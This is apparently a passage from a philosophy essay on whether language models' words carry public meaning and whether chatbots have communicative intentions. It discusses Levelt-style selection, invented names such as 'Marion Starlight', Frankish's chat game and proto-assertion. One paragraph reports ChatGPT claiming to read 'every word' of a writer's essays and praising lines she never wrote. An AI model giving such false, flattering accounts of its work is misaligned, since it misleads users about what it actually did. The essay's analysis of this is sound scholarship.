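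To explain such cases, Stone and Stojnić use models of speech production like Levelt's, in which the speaker produces the word whose entry in her mental dictionary is most active. They hold that this entry determines which word she has said, whatever she intended. The word has its meaning because a chain of earlier speakers connects her entry to the word's first use. Language models also acquire words from people's use of them and select among them when producing text, so Stone and Stojnić conclude that the models' words have their ordinary meanings. On this view, a model that writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has written a true sentence.

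This also explains what Sita said about the bat, since she selected the entry for the animal. Her case therefore supports intentions no more than it supports selection. Slips of the tongue do separate the two views, and they favour selection. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the quiz contestant at least intended to speak English. Stone and Stojnić would compare Claude to a chess program, whose moves count as chess even though it doesn't intend to follow the rules.

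Pronouns are a harder case. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", where either woman could be wearing the glasses. They argue that only the speaker's intention can determine whom "she" refers to. Stone and Stojnić think that rules of language determine this. They cite the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". People hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even if the speaker immediately explains that she meant Thatcher.

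So a rule can override a speaker's intention. But the sentence about the glasses still has more than one reading, and Stone and Stojnić say that such readings belong to different underlying structures. If a chatbot wrote the sentence, something would have to determine which structure it had produced. Stone and Stojnić would presumably look to the network's processing, as they do for words, but nobody has shown that the processing always determines the structure.

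Grindrod also defends public meaning, by separating theories of how thoughts get their meaning from theories of how words do. He thinks models that only predict text probably don't meet the conditions for meaningful thoughts but can meet those for meaningful words, because the meaning of words depends on a language that already exists. He applies the British philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names, in which some people use a name for something they know at first hand and others borrow the name from them. Claude could borrow the name "Madrid" in this way, much as a person who has never been to Spain does.

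Public meaning matters when we criticise chatbots. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays. It replied that it was reading "every word" and praised lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić point out that we can call these replies false only if they mean something. But text can be meaningful with no purpose behind it, so writing meaningful English is no evidence that a chatbot has intentions.

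### A new name for Robespierre

A photocopy of a book has meaning, even though the photocopier intends nothing, because a person wrote the original words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention that the philosopher Jessica Pepp might argue in a similar way that what chatbots write has meaning. They object that a language model, unlike a copier, writes new texts.

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how a new sentence could inherit its meaning too. Suppose a simple program takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another from its data. It might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The sentence's words and structure both come from human writing. A program that picked words at random could produce the same sentence only by chance, and they think its sentence would mean nothing. They consider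 language models closer to the first program, since models learn to write intelligible text from intelligible text and would write gibberish if trained on gibberish. Claude's sentence about Madrid could then be meaningful even if Claude has no intentions.

This account doesn't obviously work for new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, helped run the Reign of Terror and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference if nobody had called him that before. If Claude made up the name "Veltora" and wrote that Veltora is the capital of Spain, Claude would seem to be referring to Madrid.

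People usually give something a new name by intending to refer to it. If the model has no intentions, perhaps someone else's intentions connect the name with Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities and object to each.

| Whose intentions? | Objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated answers during training | Models without this training can probably do the task too |
| The developers | A team might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are |
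| The user who wrote the request | A program that generates random prompts could produce the same request by chance |
| The reader | Readers can also find words in marks left by the wind |

Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader the most promising of the four. But the problem disappears if the model itself intends to refer to Robespierre. An interpretationist, who thinks a system has intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, can readily accept that it does. Lederman and Mahowald therefore take new names to be some evidence that models have intentions, though they add that, on this view, fish would have intentions too. They also have some sympathy for the view that the new names don't refer to anyone.

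Stone and Stojnić think the name refers to Robespierre without anyone intending it to. They imagine a friend who writes the same description of "Marion Starlight" while thinking of Paul Barras, another French revolutionary, whose life he has misremembered. They judge that the text is still about Robespierre because the description fits him. This case is less clear than the slip about rats, because we could equally say that the friend has written false things about Barras.

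Researchers could look for the difference in a model by checking whether "Robespierre" is among the words Claude is poised to say before it writes "Marion Starlight". They could then replace "Robespierre" with "Danton" and see whether the biography changes to match. If it did, Claude would have chosen a person first and named him afterwards, much as people do. If they found no representation of a particular person until the details had accumulated, Stone and Stojnić's explanation would be more plausible.

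The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further than Lederman and Mahowald. Stone and Stojnić report that Cappelen and Dever consider ChatGPT a full linguistic agent that knows things, wants things and makes assertions. Stone and Stojnić object that this view doesn't explain what a communicative intention would be in such a system.

### Do people meet Grice's standard?

Stone and Stojnić themselves doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions. Developers train chatbots to write replies that score well on a model of what human raters prefer, and flattery may raise the score as much as information does. It is hard to see how scoring well could require a user to believe something because he recognises the chatbot's intention.

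It may be equally hard to show that people meet this requirement. A woman looking for her keys might say "Madrid" without looking up when her flatmate asks for the capital of Spain. She has communicated with him, but she probably didn't plan for him to believe her partly because he recognised that she wanted him to. If Grice's conditions demand more than speakers usually have in mind, a model's failure to meet them doesn't distinguish it from a person. Dropping those conditions would also remove much of the case for denying that models have communicative intentions.

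This is a good answer to anyone who relies on Grice's full definition, but it doesn't answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who require only implicit intentions. It also doesn't address a simpler difference between the woman and a chatbot. If her flatmate shouted "What?", she would say "Madrid" again because she wants him to know. Claude would also repeat its answer if asked, but that doesn't settle whether it wants the user to know anything.

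### Why would a chatbot say anything?

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, finds it hard either to accept or to deny that chatbots want to communicate. He gives them the benefit of the doubt by adopting Dennett's interpretationism. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac got married, and it said Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, and that a fan who wanted to see the town where he married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by supposing that ChatGPT believed Balzac was married there.

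Desires are harder to attribute. Frankish uses the British philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between saying something, what a person does in saying it and what she brings about by saying it. A teacher who tells a pupil that Madrid is the capital of Spain utters a sentence, informs him of a fact and perhaps convinces him. She says it because she wants him to know. Dennett's approach is to attribute to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and Frankish argues that informing people would not meet any need a chatbot has. But if a chatbot doesn't want to inform, warn or persuade anyone, it seems to have no reason to say anything, yet we can predict its replies only if we treat it as saying things for reasons.

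Frankish proposes that a chatbot has one desire, to play what he calls the chat game. A player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply as a cooperative person would, with answers that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A chess program moves its queen because it wants to play chess, not because it enjoys winning. On this view, Claude writes that Madrid is the capital of Spain because it believes this and believes that saying so is a good move in the game. It isn't informing the user, though the user may learn something.

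Frankish recognises that we could describe people's conversation as a game too. He thinks we shouldn't, because what people say is connected with everything else they do. The host's questions fit with where she seats her guests and what she says on the phone the next morning, and a wish to play a word game wouldn't explain all of that.

That reply is weaker now that models work as agents. Suppose a coding agent tells its user that the test server is down, waits until he has restarted it and then runs its tests. If he had already restarted the server, the agent would have had no reason to tell him. It seems to have told him so that he would do something about it, and the fact that it then used the server is part of the evidence. By Frankish's own standard, a desire to chat may then not be enough to explain its behaviour. The agent has no biological needs, but an agent can have a goal that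 someone else gave it.

The exchange about Madrid offers no such evidence, because Claude does nothing with the user's new knowledge. For cases like this, Iwan Williams and the philosopher Tim Bayne suggest a category between asserting something and only appearing to, which they call proto-assertion. They base it on how children come to make assertions. A toddler who says "dog" when one walks past is doing more than making a noise, but she isn't yet vouching for a claim as an adult would.

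Claude's answer also has some features of an assertion. It responds to a question, the user can ask for reasons, and Claude can correct itself. Other features are weaker, because Claude may say something different if the prompt changes, and it has less to lose than a teacher if it is wrong. The category lets us avoid choosing between two implausible answers, but it groups speakers who fall short of assertion in different ways. The toddler has very few words, though her mother can usually tell that the child wants her to look at the dog. Claude's answer can describe Madrid in detail but gives us little reason to think that Claude wants the user to know about the city.
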